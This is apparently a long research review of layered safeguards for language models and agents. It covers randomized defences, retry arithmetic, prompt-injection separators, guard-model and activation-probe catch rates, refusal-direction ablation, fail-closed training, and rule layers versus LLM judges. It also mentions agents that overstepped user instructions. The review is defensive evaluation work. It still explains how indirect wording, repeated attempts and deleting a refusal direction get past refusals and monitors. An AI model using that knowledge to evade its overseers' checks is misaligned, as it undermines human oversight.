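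Randomization can also make each verdict less informative to someone probing the system. This advantage is easily lost, because an attacker can repeat the same probe and see how often the verdict changes. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) reports simulations in which random answers misled a naive attacker, but an attacker who repeated probes could discard the unreliable answers.

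Research on image classifiers seems to make a stronger case for randomization. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better against attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, their randomized classifier was 55 percent accurate under an adaptive attack, compared with 42 percent for a classifier trained on attacked pictures. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), Pinot, Meunier and colleagues injected random noise and could guarantee 45 percent accuracy against alterations up to a fixed size, while keeping over 82 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures.

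These results are compatible with the arithmetic for safeguards. An image classifier has to name the right object, and running two doesn't show which is right when they disagree. A safeguard stack can block any request that either layer flags, if the extra false refusals are acceptable. The accuracy figures also describe one attempt per picture, whereas chatbot users can usually try again.

### Free retries

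If a prompt passes a random draw with probability p, and each attempt is an independent draw, the chance that it passes at least once in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A prompt that passes 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Randomization therefore depends on limiting or penalizing retries.

The calculation assumes the same p for every prompt, whereas *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats p as unknown. Variation between prompts can change the result considerably. If half of all prompts never pass and the other half pass 20 percent of the time, the average is still 10 percent, but only 49 percent of prompts pass within 20 attempts. Further attempts then add little, which fits the diminishing returns in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*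 (2026).

Trained refusal is already somewhat random, because chat models normally choose each word partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and how random the output was. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts got different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or full answer) on different runs. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, so many of these changes don't involve dangerous help. Some also reflect inconsistency in the automated judge.

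Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama-2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without changing the wording. With one attempt per request, their strictest automated judge found no successful answers. Over 100 attempts, it found at least one for half of the requests, while an informal check by hand found at least one for about 42 percent. The rates may be quite different for current models, but a single refusal is clearly weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

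A defence can stop exact repeats from succeeding by fixing the random draw. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They used randomized smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on what they show. When an attacker kept resubmitting the same picture, using fresh noise each time was less robust than reusing the same noise. Against a stronger attack that exploited full knowledge of the defence, the two versions were about equally robust once they used around five copies.

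Fixing the noise made almost no difference to a second defence. A third defence's accuracy under attack fell from 88 to 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern, but alternating between three patterns recovered the loss. Lucas and colleagues conclude that these defences get their robustness from other parts of the design, such as averaging over copies. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports this by proving that a majority vote over enough fixed draws performs nearly as well as the randomized classifier. However, fixing the draw doesn't help against an attacker who rewords the prompt, since each new wording gives the attacker another chance to get past any safeguard.

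Limiting attempts works against rewording too. If the system ends a session after three flags, the attacker in the 10 percent example succeeds in only 27 percent of sessions. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) tested this limit using an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. The limit blocked 75 percent of the attacks that had got past all the defences without it. An attacker can start another session, so the limit is much more effective when combined with account bans and identity checks.

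The limit also affects harmless users unevenly. If each message has an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, about one in 1,000 sessions of 20 messages reaches three flags. A nurse on a poisons ward whose questions trigger false flags 20 percent of the time would have 79 percent of such sessions end early.

### Voting over altered copies

The perturbation aggregator in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack belongs to a family of defences that vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt. The best known is *SmoothLLM* (2023). If each of N copies independently fails to produce a harmful answer with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

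Σ C(N,t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out. With nine copies and an α of 80 percent, the vote stops the attack 98 percent of the time. With an α of 40 percent, it does so only 27 percent of the time, which is worse than using one copy. Voting magnifies whatever the altered copies tend to do.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) works out, for this whole family of defences, how using more copies lowers the α needed. Stopping 95 percent of attempts takes an α of 95 percent with one copy, 81 percent with five and 75 percent with nine. Retries are still a problem, because if the alterations are new each time, an attack that the nine-copy vote stops 98 percent of the time has about an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

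The main uncertainty is α. The guarantee in *SmoothLLM* assumes that an attack stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by allowing the attack to survive with a small probability, but it still assumes that the attacker can't see the random seeds or adapt to the altered copies within a call. Attacks that rely on meaning may survive small edits. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, points out that the guarantee then provides no assurance, leaving only the protection that the unprotected model provides. This may be why the aggregator had only a small effect in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment.

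The vote is also weak evidence about α when there are few copies. If all five copies agree, the lower confidence limit on the majority's true share is 48 percent, so the true majority could be on the other side. Six unanimous copies raise the limit to 54 percent, and six is the audit's minimum for a certificate.

The defense in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) takes a vote across random subsets of the prompt's tokens, instead of altering characters, and abstains when the vote is unclear. If an attacker controls 10 of 100 tokens, a random subset of 20 avoids all ten 9.5 percent of the time, and a subset of five avoids them 58 percent of the time. But five tokens will often be too few to tell what the request is about.

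### Moving targets and frequent replacement

A moving-target defence changes part of the system so that attackers can't prepare for it. An early version for language models, described in *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), chose at random among responses that met standards for quality and toxicity. More recent work randomizes the prompt to prevent prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data.

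Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, surround the user's text with a pair of separators drawn at random from a list for each request. They assume that the attacker knows the method and the whole list of n separators, but not the draw. If a correct guess always succeeds and a wrong guess still succeeds with average probability q, the chance of a breach is

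1/n + q·(n − 1)/n

With 100 separators and a q of 5 percent, an attack has a 5.95 percent chance of succeeding. At that rate, 20 independent attempts have a 71 percent chance of at least one success. An infinitely long list of separators would lower the chance per attempt only to 5 percent, so most of the remaining risk doesn't come from guessing the separator. In tests with 1,200 attack samples, the attack success rate ranged from 1.8 percent on GPT-3.5 to 8.2 percent on Llama 3.3, and the defense added 0.06 milliseconds per request.

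If a response reveals a separator from a fixed list, an attacker can use it in later requests. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, therefore generate a new pair of separators for every request. On Llama 3.3, this cut the success of one disguised injection from 88 to 38 out of 100 attempts. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drop was from 45 to 38, which could easily be chance. No separator leaked in any of these runs, so the improvement on Llama can't have come from preventing the reuse of leaked separators. The new separators were also long and labelled "BEGIN" and "END", features that Wang and colleagues had found effective, so their format may explain the gain better than generating a new pair each time.

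Replacing whole safeguards is slower. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to find a working attack and then uses it until the developer replaces the safeguard. The attacker has a working attack two-thirds of the time if the developer replaces the safeguard every 30 days, and one-third of the time if the developer does so every 15 days. But if half of all attacks also work on the new safeguard, the share under the 15-day schedule rises to two-thirds. A replacement should therefore miss different requests than its predecessor did, as two layers in a stack should. The developer also has to measure the stack's misses again after each replacement.

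Safeguards can be updated without retraining the model. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) proposes a memory that turns observed attacks into safety rules, which guide later responses. This should help against repeats and close variants of those attacks, but undetected attacks won't produce new rules.

### Secrecy about the design

Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Wang and colleagues' defence follows the principle in form, with the random draw as the key. But Dorzhiev and Liu's separators are practically impossible to guess, and one injection still succeeded 38 percent of the time without needing the key. A guard model or probe usually has no key. Its weakness is the set of requests it misses, which a developer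 can't change as easily as a password.

Hiding the design may also conceal little. In a 2024 competition, teams wrote defences to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret, and other teams attacked them without seeing how they worked. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers got past each of the 44 accepted defences at least once. Participants often assumed, correctly, that other teams' defences resembled their own. The models are now old, but developers still draw on a small set of common designs. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) found that outsiders can closely approximate a hidden guardrail's policy with modest resources.

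The case for secrecy is that delaying attackers helps even if they eventually succeed. If a safeguard is replaced every 15 days, and attackers need 5 days to find a working attack when they know the design but 10 when they don't, secrecy cuts the share of time during which an attack works from two-thirds to one-third. In the competition, only 4 percent of the 137,063 chats extracted a secret, so attackers needed many attempts, and a real service could have penalized them.

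The strongest objection to secrecy is that it also hampers people who look for weaknesses in order to fix them. Outside researchers can't properly test a stack without examining it, and their attacks may fail only because they guessed the design wrong. Randomness makes testing harder still. Lucas and colleagues note that many defences look robust until someone designs a better attack, and that deterministic defences allow simpler and more thorough searches for failures. A developer can keep much of the delay that secrecy causes attackers by sharing details with independent evaluators under confidentiality and withholding them from the public. Evaluators should then measure the stack's miss rate with full knowledge of the design, so that the result doesn't depend on the design staying secret.

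### Withholding feedback

Hiding which layer blocked a request makes it harder for an attacker to defeat the layers one at a time. A combination lock with two dials of 100 positions takes at most 200 attempts to open if each dial clicks at the right position, and up to 10,000 if neither does. The arithmetic is less exact for safeguards, but researchers have defeated a safeguard pipeline stage by stage, according to Alotaibi and Ahmed's review of earlier work. Withholding the source of a refusal takes the developer little effort, but it makes it harder for a wrongly refused user to understand what happened or to appeal.

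*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that replaces refusals with fake answers. When the protected model refuses, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes an answer that looks harmful but contains no real help. Another model judges whether the fake is convincing and sends it back for revision if it isn't. An automated attack that mistakes the fake answer for a success stops searching.

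Zhao and colleagues tested this on six models with four attacks and four benchmarks. With the defence, attacks succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in 48 of the 96 combinations, although the rate had already been that low in 18 of them without it. On one benchmark, the strongest attack, which uses several messages, succeeded 54 to 100 percent of the time without the defence and 9 to 64 percent with it, depending on the model.

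These gains may not carry over to other attackers. By default, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the fakes, judged them for the defence and ran the attacks, so the fakes were tested against a judge much like the one they had been tuned to fool. An attacker who expects fakes can also keep searching. In the 2024 competition, all three winning defences planted false secrets, and some attackers recognised them and continued until they found the real one.

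Fake answers also make false refusals more harmful. Zhao and colleagues found no loss of quality on an instruction-following benchmark, but its tasks are very different from the borderline requests that models wrongly refuse. If the protected model wrongly refused the nurse's question about treating a poisoning, she would receive a convincing answer with no real medical content, and she might act on it.

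## Refusal training and external monitors on reworded requests

A monitor prevents a harmful answer only when the model would have given one. If the model answers a share a of harmful requests, and the monitor catches a share c of those, the share that still gets an answer is

a × (1 − c)

This formula leaves out the monitor's catch rate on requests that the model refuses, although those requests count towards the overall catch rate that researchers usually report. For example, in Karne's counts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 95 of 647 indirectly worded harmful requests, but Gemma-4-31B-IT refused 81 of those 95 on its own. The guard therefore flagged only 14 of the 340 requests that Gemma answered.

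Flags on refused requests can still be useful, because they may alert the developer to an account that keeps asking for dangerous help, and because a model that refuses once may answer on a later attempt. Karne partly allows for retries by drawing eight responses to each request and counting the request as answered if any of them complied. But a request with a 2 percent chance of success per attempt would still get eight refusals 85 percent of the time.

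Results tables can credit a guard with every refusal the protected system produces, including the model's own. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. When a guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never responds, so researchers can count the guard's blocks and the model's refusals separately. In one comparison of two systems built on the same model, the first refused all 100 harmful requests and the second refused 91. The guard produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second. These counts still don't show how much harm a guard prevents, because the model might have refused some of the requests the guard blocked. To learn how many, researchers have to test the model without the guard, as Karne did.

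### The explicitness study

Karne took the 647 requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to write the missing versions, so that each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The indirect version only implies the request's aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening. Two language-model judges checked that the aim stayed the same and that the wording became more explicit at each step. One judge was the same model that wrote the versions, so human checks are important. Two people who reviewed 100 sets found the aim unchanged in 97 and 100 of them, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83. They put all three versions in the expected order in only 38 and 33 sets. The distinction between the indirect version and the other two is therefore much better supported than the distinction between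 direct and blunt.

Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 482, 114 and 27. Karne turned off Gemma's step-by-step reasoning, and the numbers might be different with it on.

The study compared four guard models with three monitors that read Gemma's activations. The linear probe reads the last token of the request, while the attention probe learns which tokens to weight. Latent Guard needs no training. It compares a request's activations with the average activations for known harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows how the monitors did on the indirect versions, each set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. The last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer version.

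| Monitor | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | Ratio | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |

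All seven monitors caught refused requests more often than answered ones, but the gap varied enough to change their ranking. The attention probe flagged 45 percent of all the indirect requests and Qwen3Guard flagged 40 percent, but the probe caught fewer of the ones Gemma answered. gpt-oss-safeguard caught refused and answered indirect requests at nearly equal rates, but on the direct versions it caught refused requests twice as often as answered ones.

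The requests Gemma answers may be milder, in which case monitors may be right to flag them less. Karne split the guards' results into eight categories of harm, and the pooled ratio was above 1 in every category, but requests could still differ in severity within a category. Comparing blunt and indirect versions of the same request avoids this problem, and the guards also did worse on the indirect versions. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 percent of the blunt versions and 15 percent of the indirect ones. Gpt-oss-safeguard, the steadiest of the four guards, flagged 76 and 59 percent.

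A looser threshold greatly helps some monitors. At a 10 percent false-positive rate, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Few services could accept that many false flags. Miss counts also depend on the harmless text used to set the thresholds. When Karne set the 1 percent thresholds on a second collection of chatbot conversations, every monitor missed more of the 344 requests, and the best missed 258.

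Estimated from Karne's counts, the failure correlation (φ) between Gemma's refusal and Qwen3Guard is about 0.29 on the indirect versions alone. It rises to about 0.51 when all three versions are pooled, because both layers do well on blunt requests and badly on indirect ones. This is the effect of case difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, with wording as a source of difficulty. Two testers could therefore get very different values of φ for the same pair of layers because their test sets use different mixes of wording.

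### Two monitors on the budget of one

With each monitor at its own 1 percent threshold, the best pair was WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which together missed 108 of the 344 requests. WildGuard missed about 70 percent of the requests that gpt-oss-safeguard missed, compared with 51 percent of all 344. The pair flagged 1.8 percent of harmless prompts. At that same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 requests, so adding WildGuard stopped only eight more.

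Karne held each pair to a total of 1 percent and blocked a request if either monitor flagged it. The best pair missed 163 requests and a stack of all seven monitors missed 184, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. The difference between 163 and 153 could easily be chance. The pair's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 145 to 180, and gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts at this threshold vary enough between runs that Karne used the majority of three.

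Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed requests together more often than independence would predict, but the excess was at most 23 of the 344 requests and explains little of the poor result. If the misses within each pair had been independent, the best pair would still have missed 149 requests, and every other pair at least 177. The main cause is that splitting the budget gives each monitor a stricter threshold for flagging, when these monitors already miss many of the 344 requests because Karne selected ones that had got past Gemma's own refusal. The monitors' overlap with the model therefore does more damage than their overlap with each other, and adding a second monitor does little to reduce it.

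Averaging the two monitors' rankings, instead of blocking a request when either one flagged it, helped one pair. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 133 requests, 20 fewer than the best single monitor. Better rules for combining monitors might help other pairs too, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe added information to a text classifier on red-teaming exchanges.

### Explicit wording as a sign of harm

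Karne tested whether the model and the monitors all treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne defined a "harm direction" as the average difference between Gemma's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how far along it each request lay. The indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 standard deviations on this scale, and those it answered averaged 1.2. For the 284 requests that Gemma refused when direct but answered when indirect, the softer wording lowered the reading by 2.4 standard deviations. Latent Guard's threshold is 2.1 on the same scale, so it tends to miss the requests that Gemma answers.

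A similar measurement inside Qwen3Guard also fell as the wording softened, although the guard models read only the text and could in principle have responded to something else. It was 2.1 standard deviations lower on the versions Gemma answered than on the blunt versions of the same 344 requests.

These measurements show only that the readings change together, so Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly and left the text alone. Karne used half of the requests to calculate the average shift in activations from an indirect version to a blunt one, called the "explicitness direction". Karne then added this shift to the guard's activations on the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered. Without the shift, the guard flagged 26 percent of them.

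| Shift added to the guard's activations | Flagged after half a step | Flagged after a full step |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness direction | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness direction without its harm component | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness direction learned from harmless prompts | 70% | 96% |
| Random direction of the same size | 28% | 26% |

The third row gives the strongest evidence that explicitness influences the guard's decision. Karne derived that row's direction from blunt and indirect versions of 450 harmless prompts, so it contains information about wording but none about harmful requests. It still changed the verdict almost as effectively as the original direction. This evidence is good, but it comes from one guard and one kind of intervention. Karne also points out that removing one harm direction may leave information about harm elsewhere in the activations.

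Other research supports parts of this explanation. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested six models on child safety and found that adding a single harm-associated word to a seemingly innocent request made most of them behave more safely, but the word may have changed what the request meant. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guard models can give different verdicts on paraphrases. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that activation probes with over 98 percent accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new data, and attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on superficial patterns. The last two results show that monitors depend on surface features, but they don't show that explicitness is the main one.

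*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which introduced Latent Guard, gives a more favorable view of reading activations. On harmful requests that the model had accepted, Latent Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 for two of three models, with 94 percent compared with 46 percent on Llama-2-7B. Karne's results are consistent with this, since Latent Guard also missed fewer requests than Llama Guard 3 in those tests, but it missed more than the other three guard models did. Its advantage in the 2025 paper may therefore be due more to the choice of Llama Guard 3 for comparison than to the use of activations.

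### Retraining a guard on every wording

If wording misleads the guard, a developer can train it on requests that differ only in wording. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and kept 197 for testing, including 105 whose indirect versions Gemma answered. The versions of the guard differed in their training data, and Karne reset each one's threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. The last two columns show false flags on harmless prompts in indirect wording and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, that contain alarming words.

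| Training data | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | False flags, indirect wording | False flags, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changed scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

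The 98 percent catch rate comes from a guard that was trained on indirect wording only in harmful requests. It learned to treat indirect wording as suspicious, and wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless prompts phrased that way. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data nearly eliminated these false flags but reduced the catch rate to 89 percent. The guard in the last row was also trained on harmless requests with alarming words, and its training penalized departures from the original guard's scores on harmless text. These changes halved the false flags on requests with alarming words, such as the nurse's question about treating a poisoning, but those flags were still twelve times as common as with the original guard.

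Gemma answered 53 percent of the 197 test requests in their indirect versions. With the original guard in place, 41 percent of the 197 would have got past both Gemma and the guard, compared with about 6 percent with the guard trained on both kinds of request in all three wordings. Loosening the original guard's threshold couldn't have achieved this, since that guard caught only 68 percent of the answered requests even when it flagged 10 percent of harmless prompts.

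The test requests came from the same benchmarks and rewriting process as the training requests, so the gains on other requests are likely to be smaller. On 24 collections of harmful prompts that the guard had not seen, training on both kinds of request raised the average catch rate from 44 to 55 percent. That gain disappeared when Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark. Those prompts tend to discuss sensitive subjects indirectly, so the guard apparently learned to treat that style as safe. Karne found a similar pattern after retraining Llama Guard 3, but with more false flags. The version trained on both kinds of request flagged 30 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the retrained guard.

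### Several refusal pathways inside one model

A developer can also try to make the model's own refusal depend less on any single signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3, an open model. Refusal depended on a narrow harm signal and depended little on the broader representations the model uses to judge right and wrong. However, a less direct test suggested that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B draws on broader moral content.

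*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) shows how fragile refusal can be. When Coalson and Hong deleted a single direction from the activations of Llama3-8B, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2.5 to 92 percent. Earlier researchers had found several directions involved in refusal, but deleting one was often enough to disable refusal. Coalson and Hong call this failing open, and propose training the model to fail closed, so that it keeps refusing when some of its refusal pathways stop working.

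Their method repeats three steps, ten times in the main experiments:

1. Find a direction in the activations whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Delete that direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, at all layers and tokens while the model processes harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway. On harmless prompts, delete nothing and train the model to stay close to its original output.

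If h is the list of activations at one point in the model, the second step replaces it with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that together span all the directions found so far. In each round, the model can lower its training error only by refusing in a way that doesn't use those directions. This resembles the forced diversity that engineers use for redundant software, except that the redundant parts are inside one model.

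Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of attack. With their method, the average success rate of the attacks fell from about 28 percent to 1.6 percent. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist harmful disturbances of its activations, came closest at 2.1 percent. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.051), so the stronger argument for Coalson and Hong's method is that the models still answer more harmless prompts. They answered 88.5 percent, compared with 77.6 percent after latent adversarial training and about 95 percent before any extra training. This comparison may favour Coalson and Hong's method somewhat, because its training data included other prompts from both of the collections used to test responses to harmless prompts.

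The retrained Llama3-8B also provides direct evidence of redundancy. Deleting all ten directions found during training raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0 to only 1 percent. In a variant whose training deleted only the newest direction each time, the rate rose to 97 percent. Three of the ten directions could each make the model refuse more than 90 percent of harmless prompts when added alone, so these three work as separate triggers. But the redundancy is incomplete, because 17 percent of harmful requests succeeded when Coalson and Hong searched the finished model for a new direction and deleted it.

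Some weak spots remain. One kind of attack still succeeded 21.5 percent of the time against Gemma2-9B, down from 82 percent. When the attacker could write the beginning of the model's answer, the retrained Llama3-8B failed more than 83 percent of the time. Trying up to 7,200 random variations of each request still succeeded for 14 percent of requests on Llama2-7B and 12 percent on Gemma2-2B.

Coalson and Hong didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that refusal in such models depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, and that changing the activations is less effective if the reasoning stays the same. Reasoning models may therefore already have some redundancy, but a method that works only on directions in the activations might not strengthen the part of refusal that depends on written reasoning.

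It is also uncertain how well redundant refusal would handle Karne's indirect requests. If softer wording makes the model detect less harm, all of its refusal pathways could stay inactive together. Some of Coalson and Hong's results are encouraging. In one of their attacks, a second model keeps rewording a request until the target answers, and its average success rate fell from 24 to 2.3 percent. They didn't combine their models with external monitors. A developer who did so would need to measure the monitor's catch rate again, because the requests that a retrained model still answers are fewer and may also be harder for the monitor to catch.

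## Written rules and language-model judges on agent actions

The guards and probes that missed the requests Gemma answered had all learned to recognize harm from examples. With a written rule, a person decides in advance which text is dangerous, and a program looks for exactly that text. Rules and language models should therefore be more likely than other pairs of layers to fail on different cases. The best measurements of this come from AI agents, because an agent's action is a definite piece of text, such as a command or a database query, that a safeguard can check before it runs.

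### How a written rule decides

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source rule layer for agents. Each rule has a pattern, the action types it applies to, and a verdict: allow, warn, block or review (ask a human). The program compares an action with every pattern and returns the most severe verdict among the rules that match. If nothing matches, the action goes ahead by default. Before matching, the program rewrites disguised commands into plain form. Without this step, the share of dangerous actions it missed on one test set rose from 6.4 to 15.7 percent. The whole check takes about two milliseconds, and a developer can trace every block to a named rule.

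A blocklist stops only what it lists, so it misses any dangerous action that nobody wrote down. Yang tested a list of 50 patterns for well-known dangerous commands. It never flagged a harmless action, but it missed 85 to 88 percent of the dangerous ones. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found a similar weakness in an eight-rule checker for agents' work. The checker raised no false alarms, but it couldn't detect an agent that looked up an order again when it should have read the policy, because no rule specified which tool the agent had to use first.

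Permission rules list what the agent may do without further checks. If a rule is too broad, no other layer checks the actions it wrongly allows, so its misses add to those of the other layers. By contrast, an action that a blocklist misses still goes to the next layer. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had approved general-purpose interpreters, which can run almost any code. In auto mode, where a classifier replaces most requests for approval, Claude Code ignores these broad rules so that the classifier can check the commands.

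### How a judge decides

A language-model judge reads the proposed action and returns a verdict. It can take into account the action's purpose and destination, which pattern-matching rules mostly can't. For example, the same command might send usage statistics to the team's own server or stolen passwords to an attacker's, and a rule that matches only the command treats both the same way.

Yang tried to close this gap with better rules. In a second report, also titled *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), an extra pack of rules for cloud services raised accuracy on a held-out test set from 48 to 56 percent. Accuracy didn't change for databases, monitoring and software packages, three categories where the verdict depends mainly on the action's purpose. Four language-model judges scored between 83.6 and 85.2 percent on the same set. But some of Yang's examples pair a harmless action with a harmful one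 that has identical text. No rule can tell the two apart, and neither can a judge that sees only the action.

Anthropic's auto-mode classifier therefore also reads the user's messages. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A written rule against the action would prevent that mistake, but it would also block the action when the user had agreed.

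Judges can also fail at checks that are easy for a program. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge received the full transcript and the source code of the grading program, but still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program caught. The comparison favours the program because it leaves out violations that only a judge would notice. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) reports that judges often overlook an agent that carries out an unsafe request without agreeing to it in words.

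### Which actions they miss together

To measure the overlap, Yang ran 174 pattern rules and four judges on 1,119 labelled actions. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Of the actions, 560 were labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn", and Yang left the "warn" actions out of the error counts. The test did not include attackers who adapted to the safeguards.

The rules and one judge both missed 7 of the dangerous actions, close to the 8 expected if they failed independently. Two judges both missed 29, compared with about 6 expected.

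These counts treat an escalation to a human as a catch. If escalations count as misses, any two judges gave the protection of 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge gave that of 1.9 to 2.1. Unequal miss rates explain little of this difference, since complete coupling would have given 1.0 to 1.2 for every pair. All six pairs of judges missed the same actions significantly more often than expected by chance, while none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge did.

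On the stricter count, 19 dangerous actions got past all four judges, and the rules caught 17 of them. Combined with any single judge, the rules missed only 7 to 14 actions. A developer who already runs one judge would therefore have caught more dangerous actions by adding these rules than by adding the other three judges, which would also cost far more to run.

By Yang's estimates, case difficulty explains between 31.8 and 61.8 percent of the judges' overlap. Adding the rules to the layers used to score difficulty lowered the estimate from 61.8 to 48.1 percent on the stricter count. The rules' misses do little to predict which actions judges find hard, which is desirable in a diverse pair. Yang also tested whether disguised commands tended to fool two judges at once. They did so less often than other commands, but there were too few joint misses to support a firm conclusion.

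### Why a layer's own accuracy misled

Three of the judges, all Claude models, missed the same 32 dangerous actions on the stricter count. The table shows how many of these each possible addition caught.

| Added layer | Share of all dangerous actions it misses | Caught, of the 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 174 pattern rules | 13.9% | 28 |
| The same rules plus a cloud rule pack | 11.1% | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge | 9.8% | 13 |
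| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

A designer who chose by individual accuracy would pick GPT-5.5, which caught less than half as many of the 32 as the rules did. The cloud pack added nothing to the stack, because all four judges had already caught every action that it newly caught on the test set it was meant to help with. The same designer would still count it as a clear improvement, since it cut the rules' own misses by 20 percent.

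The short list missed 85.7 percent of dangerous actions but caught two that the three judges had missed. Across all four ways of choosing three judges, Yang reports that the rules add 86 catches with or without the pack, a fourth judge adds 22, and the short list adds 9. These totals count some actions more than once. The weak short list therefore contributed more than the much better pack, which added nothing, but far less than a competent rule layer.

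The pack result covers one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so it doesn't show that extending rules is generally useless. Yang's pack came from separate development material, and most of what it covered was easy for a judge. The result suggests that extending rules would work better if the new rules were based on actions that the judges miss.

### Results on each test set

The 1,119 actions come from three test sets that Yang's own project produced. Yang used the first to tune the rules. The second is larger, and Yang wrote extra rules for some of the actions in it that the first version missed. The third covers cloud accounts, databases and software packages, which the rules weren't written for. The table's figures for multiplication-equivalent layers use the stricter count, but its figures for the rules' own misses treat escalations as catches.

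| Test set | Dangerous actions | Missed by the rules | Rules plus one judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to tune the rules | 129 | 6.2% | at least 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Rules extended after testing | 344 | 6.1% | 1.7 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Outside the rules' coverage | 87 | 52.9% | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
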